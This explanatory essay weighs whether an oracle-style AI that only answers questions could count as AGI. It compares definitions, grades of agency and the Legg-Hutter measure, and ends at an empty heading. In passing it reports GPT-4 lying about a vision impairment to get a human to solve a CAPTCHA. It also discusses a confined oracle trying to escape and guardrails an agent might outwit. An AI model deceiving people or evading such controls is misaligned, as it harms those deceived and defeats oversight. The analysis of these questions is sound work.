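# Whether a non-agentic AI system could count as artificial general intelligence, and who or what decides

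## What AGI, agency and embodiment mean, and the two questions in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an artificial system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess engine or a pocket calculator, which beats them at only one. For decades the term referred to something hypothetical. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years before, and that by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

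More evidence about Astra would not settle that disagreement on its own, because people also disagree about what AGI is. Some think a system must pursue goals or have a body to count as AGI, while others think one that only answered questions could count. They also disagree about who or what decides whether a system qualifies.

### Where the term came from

Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper warning that new technologies would upset the military balance. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a factory to planning a battle. He added that they need not be conscious. The term spread through a separate coinage. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term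 “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use some years after he began using the term himself. He has never thought the name perfect because, he writes, no real system will be totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

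Gubrud's definition depends on what people can use a system for. It doesn't specify whether the system does the work itself or helps a person do it, and later definitions differ on this.

### Five definitions

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, whose charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted this wording in April 2018, when the charter was new. OpenAI has not kept to it, and its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, restated its mission without defining AGI.

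*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most "cognitive" tasks. Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, co-wrote the paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. Robotics researchers have set a different target. The highest of the five levels in *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) is an all-purpose robot that can meet a wide range of everyday human needs.

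| Source | What counts as AGI | Autonomy in the wording? | Body in the wording? | Economic output in the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, later-superseded mission page | Systems generally smarter than humans | No | No | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | No | No | No |
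| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | A match for the important aspects of human cognition | No | No | No |
| *Toward Embodied AGI* | All-purpose robotic agents that meet everyday needs | Implied ("agents") | Yes | No |

A "no" in the table means that the definition does not mention a feature, though it may still imply it. The charter does not mention bodies, but much of the work that people pay for is physical, so a strict reader might conclude that "most economically valuable work" requires a body. Genewein and colleagues do not mention autonomy in their definition, but they base it on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages the performance of an *agent* over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight.

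### Grades of agency

Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions toward goals. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that philosophers usually require these actions to be intentional. That requirement raises the question of whether a machine has mental states. Much of the work on AI sets this question aside and judges agency by what a system does; *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) does so explicitly. Even in this behavioral sense, "agency" has at least three meanings, and an argument about AGI can go wrong by shifting from one to another.

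The weakest is *serving a given goal*, in which the system chooses outputs that further an aim someone else supplies. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) calls this functional agency and sets three conditions for it. The system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat fails because it has no model of outcomes of its own and never adjusts its rule. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, meets the conditions to a modest degree because it has learned correlations between prompts and responses and adapts to what came earlier in the conversation. People meet the conditions much more fully because they can imagine how things would have gone had they acted differently and can revise how they learn.

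*Acting unprompted over many steps* is more demanding. Someone may start such a system with a single instruction, but it then needs no new prompt for each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which the system gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and repeats. Wissuchek and Zschech's example of a non-agentic system is an analytical tool that runs only when a human starts it. They contrast it with a coding assistant that watches a programmer's work and changes code as it goes.

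The strongest grade of agency is *setting one's own goals*. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, which is all that functional agency involves, from autonomy in ends. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, find that current AI agents mostly have autonomy in means. A driverless car, for example, works out how to reach the destination its passenger chooses, whereas animals and people also form and revise their final goals. If that is right, a definition of AGI that required this grade of agency would exclude every chatbot and most AI agents now in use. Few people who say that AGI must be agentic can mean that it must set its own goals.

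These grades are a simplification. Chai and Railton themselves prefer a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, each of which a system can have in varying degrees.

Autonomy, which is how far a system works without human direction, is also distinct from capability, which is how well it works. Chai and Railton give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, checks the dust from time to time and turns itself on when there is enough of it. It has a fair amount of autonomy but very little capability. Conversely, a capable system can have little autonomy. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent has low autonomy if it pauses for human approval at frequent checkpoints. Removing the checkpoints increases its autonomy without changing the model's capability. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework accordingly rates autonomy on a separate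 scale.

Acting does not require a body either. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot in having direct access to tools such as code, file systems, browsers and outside services, so it can take an action instead of only describing it. A system with that access could transfer money or wipe a database. Embodiment, a narrower idea, means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Levels of AGI framework treats physical abilities as increasing a system's generality but not as required for it.

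### An oracle in a hospital

One imaginary system helps test all of these definitions. Suppose it answers any question in any field as well as an expert in that field. It does nothing unless asked, has no tools, and keeps no aims from one question to the next. A system that only answers questions is usually called an *oracle*.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) counts an oracle as agentic if it has either access to an environment or goal-directed control, which means breaking a goal into parts, posing intermediate questions, checking partial results, revising the plan and deciding when to stop. The oracle in this example has no access to an environment, by stipulation. Goal-directed control is harder to exclude, because difficult questions take many steps to answer, and a system working through them is doing something like pursuing a goal until it finishes. The example therefore lets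 the oracle take steps towards an answer but carry nothing over afterwards. So the oracle may well serve a given goal, in the weak sense above, but it never acts unprompted or sets a goal. A stricter oracle that took no intermediate steps would be easier to call non-agentic, but less plausible.

A hospital might use the oracle for one working day, with staff typing questions at any terminal and attaching scans or test results. A junior doctor enters the history and blood results of a patient with an unexplained fever. The oracle returns a ranked list of diagnoses, the test that would distinguish the top two, and a drug dose adjusted for the patient's weak kidneys. A pharmacist asks whether nine medicines are safe together. A surgeon asks for the steps of an operation she last saw ten years ago, and a manager asks for a plan for managing beds over the winter. Each of them gets the answer a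 leading specialist would give.

At eleven the laboratory posts a dangerously high potassium reading. The oracle could explain what to do about it, but does nothing because nobody has asked. It does not order the test it recommended that morning, or notice in the afternoon that nobody else has ordered it. If the doctor returns at four, she has to enter the whole case again. The oracle also cannot feel an abdomen or put in a drip.

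These failures have different causes. Ordering a test requires access to the hospital's computers, and noticing that a test never happened requires a process that keeps running. Neither requires a body, but putting in a drip does. A hospital could fix the first two failures without changing the oracle. A timer could send it the latest readings every minute with the question "What should be done now?", and a program could carry out the reply. Engineers use the term *harness* for the software around a model that runs such a loop and executes the model's actions. The oracle and the harness together would act unprompted over many steps, though the oracle alone still would not.

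During the day at the hospital, the oracle would be most useful on a rare disease and no help in chasing a late laboratory result. This is nearly the opposite of a common expectation about which work stays with people. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* cites authors who think that complex cases, rare diseases and nuanced clinical judgement might still require human agency.

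### Being AGI and being accepted as AGI

Whether the oracle is AGI depends on the definition of AGI. It seems to qualify easily as Genewein and colleagues use the term, provided that giving the right answer counts as performing the task. It does not qualify under OpenAI's charter, because it has little or no autonomy. *Toward Embodied AGI* would exclude it because it has no body.

A different question is what would lead people to *accept* that a system is AGI. They might go by a capability test, which is a set of tasks with a stated pass mark. They might go by social recognition, which means that experts or the public call a system AGI and expect no one to disagree. Or they might defer to an institutional ruling from a body with the authority to make one, such as a court or a panel set up under a contract.

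Better evidence about a system may not settle whether it is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The test used five families of definition and one sceptical position. The claim held under the family based on task performance but not under three others. The economic family yielded no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the sceptical position allowed no yes-or-no answer. Because a single author chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, the exercise illustrates that verdicts can split but doesn't measure how often they do. Aguilera Briones also discusses a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed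 about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Aguilera Briones argues that such disagreement gives power to whoever sets the definition, because the definition determines when anyone can announce that AGI has arrived.

The oracle could be AGI without being accepted as AGI, and the reverse is also possible. If cognitive performance is all that matters, the oracle is AGI from its first day, but a public that expects AGI to behave like a colleague might regard it as a kind of search engine and keep waiting for AGI. If the charter's definition is correct and autonomy is essential, the oracle is not AGI, but doctors who had relied on it for a year might still call it AGI, and newspapers might do the same. A contract panel bound by the charter's wording would have to rule against them all. Some people would reply that "AGI" means whatever competent speakers apply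 it to, so no further fact remains once usage has settled. That view needs its own argument and cannot be assumed at the start.

The oracle is hypothetical, and the industry is not moving toward it. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of enterprise AI were exploring or developing agents, though "exploring" may involve little work. Better evidence comes from what AI systems have already done. The examples Genewein and colleagues list include translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and autonomously finding, validating and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Developers of the leading systems of 2026 build them to act. To make a non-agentic AGI, a developer would now have to deliberately withhold the tools and the running loop that competitors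 routinely supply.

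## The case that general intelligence requires agency

Developers build agentic systems because customers find them useful, but that does not show that general intelligence requires agency. Some who think it does argue from the meaning of "intelligence", which they take to be success at reaching goals. Others point to abilities, such as exploring and learning from mistakes, that a system without agency seems to lack. A few hold that a system must set its own goals to be generally intelligent.

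### Intelligence as success at goals

The most exact version of the argument from definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and found three common features: an individual dealing with an outside environment; some notion of success, which implies a goal; and a stress on learning, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment beforehand. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On this view, a system with no goals has nothing to succeed at. Legg and Hutter allow that something without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they say nobody could observe its intelligence and it would make no practical difference.

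Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula. An agent, written π, is any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action. An environment, written μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a good player who notices that the coins are biased will change policy. The reward takes the place of instructions, just as an experimenter who can't explain a task to a rat can feed it when it does the right thing. They wanted a measure that would also work for machines that don't understand language.

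An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does everywhere:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **E** is the set of all environments whose behavior a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
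- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The sum needs unequal weights because it runs over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. People score better on intelligence tests when they follow this principle. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

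The formula also takes generality into account. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would do extremely well in the chess environment and very badly in almost every other, so its total would be very low. A crude program that recorded which actions had worked in the past would score higher.

### How an oracle would score

Suppose an oracle and an agent are tested in three environments. Predicting a sequence has a complexity of 2 bits, and answering questions and exploring have a complexity of 3 bits each. In the exploration environment, a system can find the reward only by trying moves and remembering what happened. An oracle that remembers nothing between exchanges scores 0 there and a perfect 1 in the other two. A mediocre all-round agent scores 0.7 in all three.

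| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Oracle's reward | Weighted | Agent's reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence prediction | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Question answering | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.7 | 0.0875 |
| Exploration | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.0875 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.375** | | **0.35** |

The oracle scores higher, but these numbers are only illustrative, and small changes reverse the result. If exploration were the 2-bit environment and sequence prediction had 3 bits, the oracle would total 0.25 and the agent would still total 0.35.

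Such a change need not reflect any fact about the environments, because K depends on the *reference machine*, roughly the programming language in which one measures a program's length. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, but Legg and Hutter concede that it can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple, but admit they have no elegant solution.

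The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. With equal weights on the three toy environments, the oracle would average 0.67, slightly below the agent's 0.7.

No one can settle the matter by calculating the real scores either, because no program can compute K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute because, they said, turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

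The toy case still shows that the measure requires the system to have an output channel and the evaluator to set a reward, but doesn't require inner goals. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what happens inside an agent, and they accept that a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. The environment always sends the first signal and then takes turns with the agent, so every action in the formula is a response to a prompt. The definition requires only the weakest grade of agency, serving a given goal. An oracle already has that, so a strong oracle can outrank a weak agent.

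A defender of the argument might point out that an oracle that scored nothing wherever exploring mattered could never get the highest possible score. That score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that explores and plans ahead by considering every possible future at each turn and choosing the action with the greatest expected reward. But AGI requires only something like human-level intelligence, and the formula doesn't specify a passing score. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on the scale. They even suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people, since much of the human brain specializes in handling information from human senses.

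### Exploring, planning and learning from mistakes

The oracle's zero for exploration leads to a better argument that doesn't depend on any formula. When people call an intelligence general, they usually mean, among other things, that it can cope with something new, which often involves trying things out, following a plan for a long time, and doing better after a mistake. Legg and Hutter cite a statement by 52 experts whose account of intelligence covers reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, a grasp of complicated ideas, quick learning, and learning from experience. The hospital oracle does well on most of that list but doesn't learn from experience. If a doctor follows its advice and the patient gets worse, it will give the same advice about the next patient with the same symptoms unless somebody tells it what happened.

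Most intelligence tests would miss this failure because they are static, meaning they pose one-off problems and record the answers. In a dynamic test, the tester gives feedback after each attempt and watches whether the person improves. Legg and Hutter prefer dynamic tests, partly because a quick learner with little schooling can look unintelligent on a static one. The oracle is the opposite case, since it has vast knowledge but no way to add to it. Legg and Hutter also hold that solving a hard problem immediately reflects experience rather than intelligence, and that success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator".

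They illustrate planning with a playground slide. An agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom forever. The oracle could easily explain why climbing is better, but it would not be there on the next turn to see whether anyone had climbed.

Chai and Railton give a deeper reason for thinking that these abilities belong together, which is that agents learn by acting. An agent acts on an expectation that the outcome may contradict, so every action is also an experiment. They cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became stronger as its developers removed human input. They also argue that the first organisms had to find food and avoid threats, that they learned about their surroundings by acting, and that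 intelligence and agency then evolved together. If they are right, agency is a large part of how a system becomes intelligent, and a system given agency only at the end of its development would have gone without that help.

Chai and Railton describe agents using a profile of seven capacities, and the oracle falls short on several of them. It can represent a situation, estimate which course of action would turn out best, choose one, and draw up a plan. But their definitions of decision-making and planning also include starting the behavior and carrying it out, which the oracle can't do. It also has almost no autonomy, and it can't learn from the difference between what it expected and what happened, because it rarely finds out what happened.

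The best reply is that a system may need to act to learn an ability without needing to act to use it. AlphaZero learned by playing, but once trained, it could recommend equally good moves to a person who moved the pieces herself. Much of the hospital's exploring can be divided in the same way. The oracle chooses the test that will separate two likely diagnoses, which takes expertise. A nurse can draw the blood and type in the result, which takes much less.

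The formula supports this reply. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is just a rule that maps a history to a next action. If someone gave the oracle the whole history of an exploration task on every turn and asked what to try next, its answers would be an agent's actions. It scores zero in the table because it is assumed to keep no record, which a notebook would fix. It is an empirical question whether systems that answer well also choose good moves in unfamiliar surroundings, and interactive benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 are meant to test this.

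A critic can object that the oracle, the notebook and the nurse explore together as one system, so the oracle shouldn't get all the credit. That seems fair, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because scientists also rely on notebooks and technicians and we don't consider them less intelligent for it.

Learning is harder to hand over to someone else. A notebook helps only as long as the oracle can take in everything relevant each time, whereas a surgeon with twenty years of practice doesn't reread her old cases before every operation. General intelligence may not require forming lasting new memories, since some people with severe amnesia can't form them but still reason, converse and draw on what they knew before, and few would say they have lost their general intelligence. But the oracle's knowledge would go out of date. An expert-level answer about a new virus requires knowledge that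 no expert had the year before, so somebody would have to keep retraining the oracle to keep it at expert level in every field.

Retraining, however, doesn't turn a system into an agent. Chai and Railton themselves say that people do not usually regard image classifiers, or the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, as agents, because they only predict and categorize. Yet these systems acquired their skill by having their errors corrected during training, so a system can learn from mistakes without acting on the world. The argument from missing abilities is therefore a strong case that AGI must be able to learn, but a weaker case that it must be able to act. The case for acting depends on how much of general intelligence can be learned *only* by intervening, which nobody has shown.

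### Goals of one's own

Some critics of AI say general intelligence requires the strongest grade of agency. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that a truly general system would have to identify and refine its goals without human help. They argue that it would therefore have to want something, which no algorithm can do.

Their account of wanting begins with living cells. An organism continually rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, and those parts exist only because the whole organism does. It also regulates its boundary with its surroundings, so it can respond to them according to what is good or bad for it. Roli and colleagues think this is enough for an organism to have goals without consciousness, and they attribute goals even to bacteria. A computer program does not make or maintain itself. In their view, its inputs entirely determine its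 outputs, however intricate the steps in between, so nothing matters to it. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) again treats self-manufacture as the source of an organism's own goals.

One argument that general intelligence requires agency is that improvisation depends on having goals. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another. A creature with a goal can find a new use, but Roli and colleagues argue that a program can work only with the categories its designers supplied, explicitly or implicitly. A program could deduce that the block can crack coconuts if it had a list of properties that included hard corners and a rule about hitting breakable things, but then it would not have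 discovered anything. They think a robot would have the same limitation. It might push the block around at random, but it couldn't tell that finding a sharp edge was progress and moving the block to the left was not.

This example is less convincing now than when the paper came out in January 2022, before ChatGPT. A current chatbot, asked how to open a coconut with only an engine block, would very probably suggest striking it on a corner, though no programmer wrote a rule about coconuts. Roli and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and reply that a learning system's categories are implicit in its training data and in the measure of success its designers chose. But if every use a program finds counts as already implicit, no discovery by a program could be evidence against their claim. They also grant that observation may never separate real agency from a sophisticated imitation,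 and they defend their account as the better explanation of how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That could be a good reason for a biologist to accept the account, but it gives no reason to expect AI to fail at any particular task.

Another reply is to reject the premise that a program's outputs depend only on its inputs and not on any internal history. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* points out that a language model has gigabytes of weights from training and a long record of the current conversation. This answers the premise about history but not the one about self-maintenance, since the model did not build those weights and does nothing to preserve them.

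Roli and colleagues also conclude that computers cannot reproduce everything organisms do. Legg and Hutter had earlier written that standard physics contains no incomputable laws and that no experiment suggests any exist. If they are right and organisms are wholly physical, a large enough computer could in principle simulate an organism, and the simulated organism would improvise as the real one does. Roli and colleagues might answer that somebody would have to fix the simulation's categories in advance. But a simulation that tracked particles would need only the categories of physics, not one for coconut-cracking tools. Nobody could run such a simulation in practice, but the conclusion about what computers cannot reproduce still looks like the weakest point in Roli and colleagues' case.

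It is also unclear why the goals have to be the system's own. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) defines AGI as "work on command", which is nearly the opposite of choosing one's own goals. An employee who spends her career on projects her firm chooses is no less intelligent for it. Roli and colleagues themselves wonder why anyone would want a machine that chose its own goals, since it might not share human interests or submit to human control.

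The demand that an agent set its own goals conflicts with the argument from definition. Legg and Hutter considered placing the reward inside the agent, as pain is inside a person. They saw that an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make their measure of intelligence meaningless. Anyone who relies on their definition therefore needs somebody other than the agent to determine its reward.

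### The start button

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues, without relying on a theory of the cell, that software cannot be an agent. He begins with a test of OpenAI's model GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a group that evaluates AI systems. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it messaged a human worker for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had given it hints but had not told it to lie. Calderonio asks whether the lie was the machine's action.

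Calderonio answers with a thought experiment about a car factory that runs without people, except that a human must press a start button at the beginning of each production cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots redesign the car and make a substitute from other parts. Calderonio says that the robots only carried out a program that included the capacity to adapt, toward a purpose set by the person at the button, and did not decide to adapt.

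His verdict is the same for a more capable factory. He imagines one that can produce any object, but it still waits for someone to choose an object and press the button. People also react to triggers such as alarm clocks, but a person can hear the alarm and stay in bed. He thinks giving the program a random chance of refusing its instructions wouldn't help either, because any refusal would express the will of the programmer who added that chance.

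This argument has some force when applied to responsibility, because a person who starts a machine knowing that it will improvise has still chosen to start it. It is less convincing about agency, because pressing the button can become a trivial part of how the system runs. A hospital could start the oracle's harness once and leave it running for ten years, with a clock and laboratory readings supplying every later input. Calderonio would say that the system still depends on that first press, but then the distinction rests on an event ten years earlier and not on anything the system does now. People don't start themselves either, and genes and upbringing shape what they later want. Calderonio replies that children outgrow their parents' control while software never escapes its need for an input, but the hospital example puts that claim about software in doubt.

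If these arguments work, they apply to every computer program. Roli and colleagues explicitly include robots, and Calderonio includes any system built from inputs and outputs. Someone who accepts either argument should therefore conclude that no existing software has the agency required for AGI, whether it is a coding agent that runs for a week or an oracle that answers one question. They can't use the argument to show that an oracle lacks something today's AI agents have, and that comparison is the one that matters for whether a non-agentic system could be AGI.

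Calderonio draws two requirements for AGI from earlier definitions, generality and agency, and he does not object to calling current models general. His factory that makes anything on request would be completely general but, on his account, would have no agency. Anyone who thinks that generality is what matters can therefore use his example to argue that AGI does not require agency.

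## The case that a system which only answers could be AGI

Those who would call the hospital oracle AGI think of intelligence as competence. Suppose a retired physician gives the right answer to any colleague who calls but never calls anyone herself. Nobody would say she lacks intelligence because she lacks initiative. On this view, initiative is a separate trait, closer to ambition or diligence, and a machine could be AGI without it.

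*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, can still be very intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require the power to act. But the patient still has goals, as does the physician, so neither example shows that intelligence can exist without them. The competence view needs the further claim that knowing how to achieve a goal is different from having it. Bengio and his colleagues make that claim about science, where they think a system could model the behaviour of agents without being one. For example, it might predict a chess champion's next move without preferring either player to win.

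This view has a precedent in the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation and so only has to reply. Johnson, writing for the University of California, connects Turing's question with a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks of UC San Diego. They argue from behavior that current large language models already have human-level intelligence. If only behavior counts, a lack of inner drives is no objection. But starting things is also behavior, so the argument favors the oracle only if its replies are the behavior that matters. A doctor might well disagree after seeing it ignore a dangerous potassium reading that no one had asked about.

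### Scoring skill and autonomy separately

According to *Defining AI Agents*, one principle that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out in *Levels of AGI* (2023) is to judge a system by the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them, whatever process it uses. They rate systems on performance and on generality, the range of tasks a system covers. They also rate autonomy, but Aguilera Briones notes that they treat it as a feature of how people and the system work together and do not require it for any level of AGI.

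Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the performance thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" AGI at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. On this scheme, the systems of about 2024 had reached only the lowest grade, "Emerging". If answering counts as performing a task, the hospital oracle is at least an Expert AGI with very little autonomy, a combination that Morris and colleagues' scheme allows.

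One reason to keep the scales separate is that developers can change one without the other, for example by removing an agent's approval checkpoints. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a single agent, with the same model, tools and environment, at five levels of autonomy that differ only in the user's role. This example gives limited support to the case for the oracle, because the agent could already act and its developer merely restricted it. It doesn't show whether a system that had never been able to act would have become as capable.

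Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues for classifying systems as simply "narrow" or "general". They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. On this scale, the oracle might rank below a good human colleague but far above any specialist program. Whether it is AGI would then depend on how much generality AGI requires.

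Kahl argues that debates about AGI often confuse competence with agency. He grants that current systems are gaining general competence, but he reserves the name "AGI" for agents of the kind that matters for governance. Such an agent must exist continuously, so that its history shapes its deliberation and resetting it would destroy something a fresh copy could not replace. The oracle fails this condition because it keeps nothing from one question to the next. Current AI systems also fail, since people can restart and copy them. The condition may be useful to a lawmaker who wants to know whether a machine could ever be answerable for what it does, but it is no reason to think that the oracle's medical advice is less intelligent than a doctor's.

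### Oracles, tools and services

Years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, researchers were discussing designs for capable systems that would not act on their own. These designs omit different features of agency, and some keep more of them than their names suggest.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed how to control and use an oracle AI in a 2012 paper. Early work of this kind mostly assumed that a superintelligence already existed and considered how to confine it so that it could only answer questions. A confined superintelligence might still have many goals, and its answers could be attempts to get out. It would be an agent, just as a prisoner who can only send letters is, so a system that only answers questions can still be agentic.

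Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed *tool AI* in 2012 as an alternative to agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Such a tool does not produce its output to further an aim of its own. Critics have replied that tools tend to become agents because people gain by letting them act.

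In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that general ability might come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover any task people wanted done. He called this *comprehensive AI services*. The collection could provide every ability that people associate with AGI even though no single service was general. Whether AGI would then exist depends on whether a collection can count as a system.

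### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent design is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents. They identify three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes in the world to others). A system can have more or less of each. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goal-directedness.

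It has two parts. The first, the *world model*, studies observations and proposes theories about what caused them. It assigns each theory a probability, which is higher if the theory makes the observations likely and lower if the theory takes more words or symbols to express. The second part, the *inference machine*, receives a question together with a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It does this by averaging over the theories:

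P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data), summed over all theories

The vertical bar means "given". Each theory makes its own prediction, which counts in proportion to the theory's probability given the data.

Suppose a hospital patient has had a fever for ten days despite taking an antibiotic, and cultures have found no bacteria. An infection may have survived the drug, or the drug itself may be causing the fever. A doctor asks whether the fever will go away within two days if she stops the antibiotic.

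The infection theory takes 3 bits to state and the drug theory takes 5. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The observations have a probability of 0.1 under the infection theory and 0.6 under the drug theory. Multiplying each starting weight by the matching probability gives 0.0125 and 0.01875. The system then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1, which gives a probability of 0.4 for the infection theory and 0.6 for the drug theory.

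| Theory | Starting weight | Probability of the data | Probability of the theory given the data | Chance that the fever goes | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving infection | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Reaction to the drug | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| **Total** | | | **1** | | **0.62** |

The system answers that the fever has a 62 per cent chance of going away. A system that used only the likelier theory would have given 90 per cent. The 2025 paper argues that ordinary training often leads to such overconfidence, because a network that puts all the probability on one good explanation scores as well as a network that spreads it over several.

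Realistic questions involve far too many theories to list, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the sum, partly from synthetic examples that the world model generates. No one knows whether this would work at the necessary scale. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on domain-specific theories that are short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate.

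Other features of the design are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. A language model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human aims along with human knowledge. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that X" as an observation and X as one possible explanation for it, so it would treat a boast in the training data as information about the person who made it. It would also keep no memory between questions, since an agent needs some lasting record of what it is pursuing. Finally, each question should have exactly one correct probability, given the theories and the data. A system that had found that probability could not choose a different answer because of the effects it would have.

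Bengio and colleagues' plans for Scientist AI imply that it could be AGI on the competence view, although they do not present it as a candidate. They want it to act as a *guardrail*, checking what an AI agent proposes to do and blocking anything too risky. They say the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could outwit it. A guardrail for an agentic AGI would therefore have to match it in everything except acting.

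### What LawZero has published

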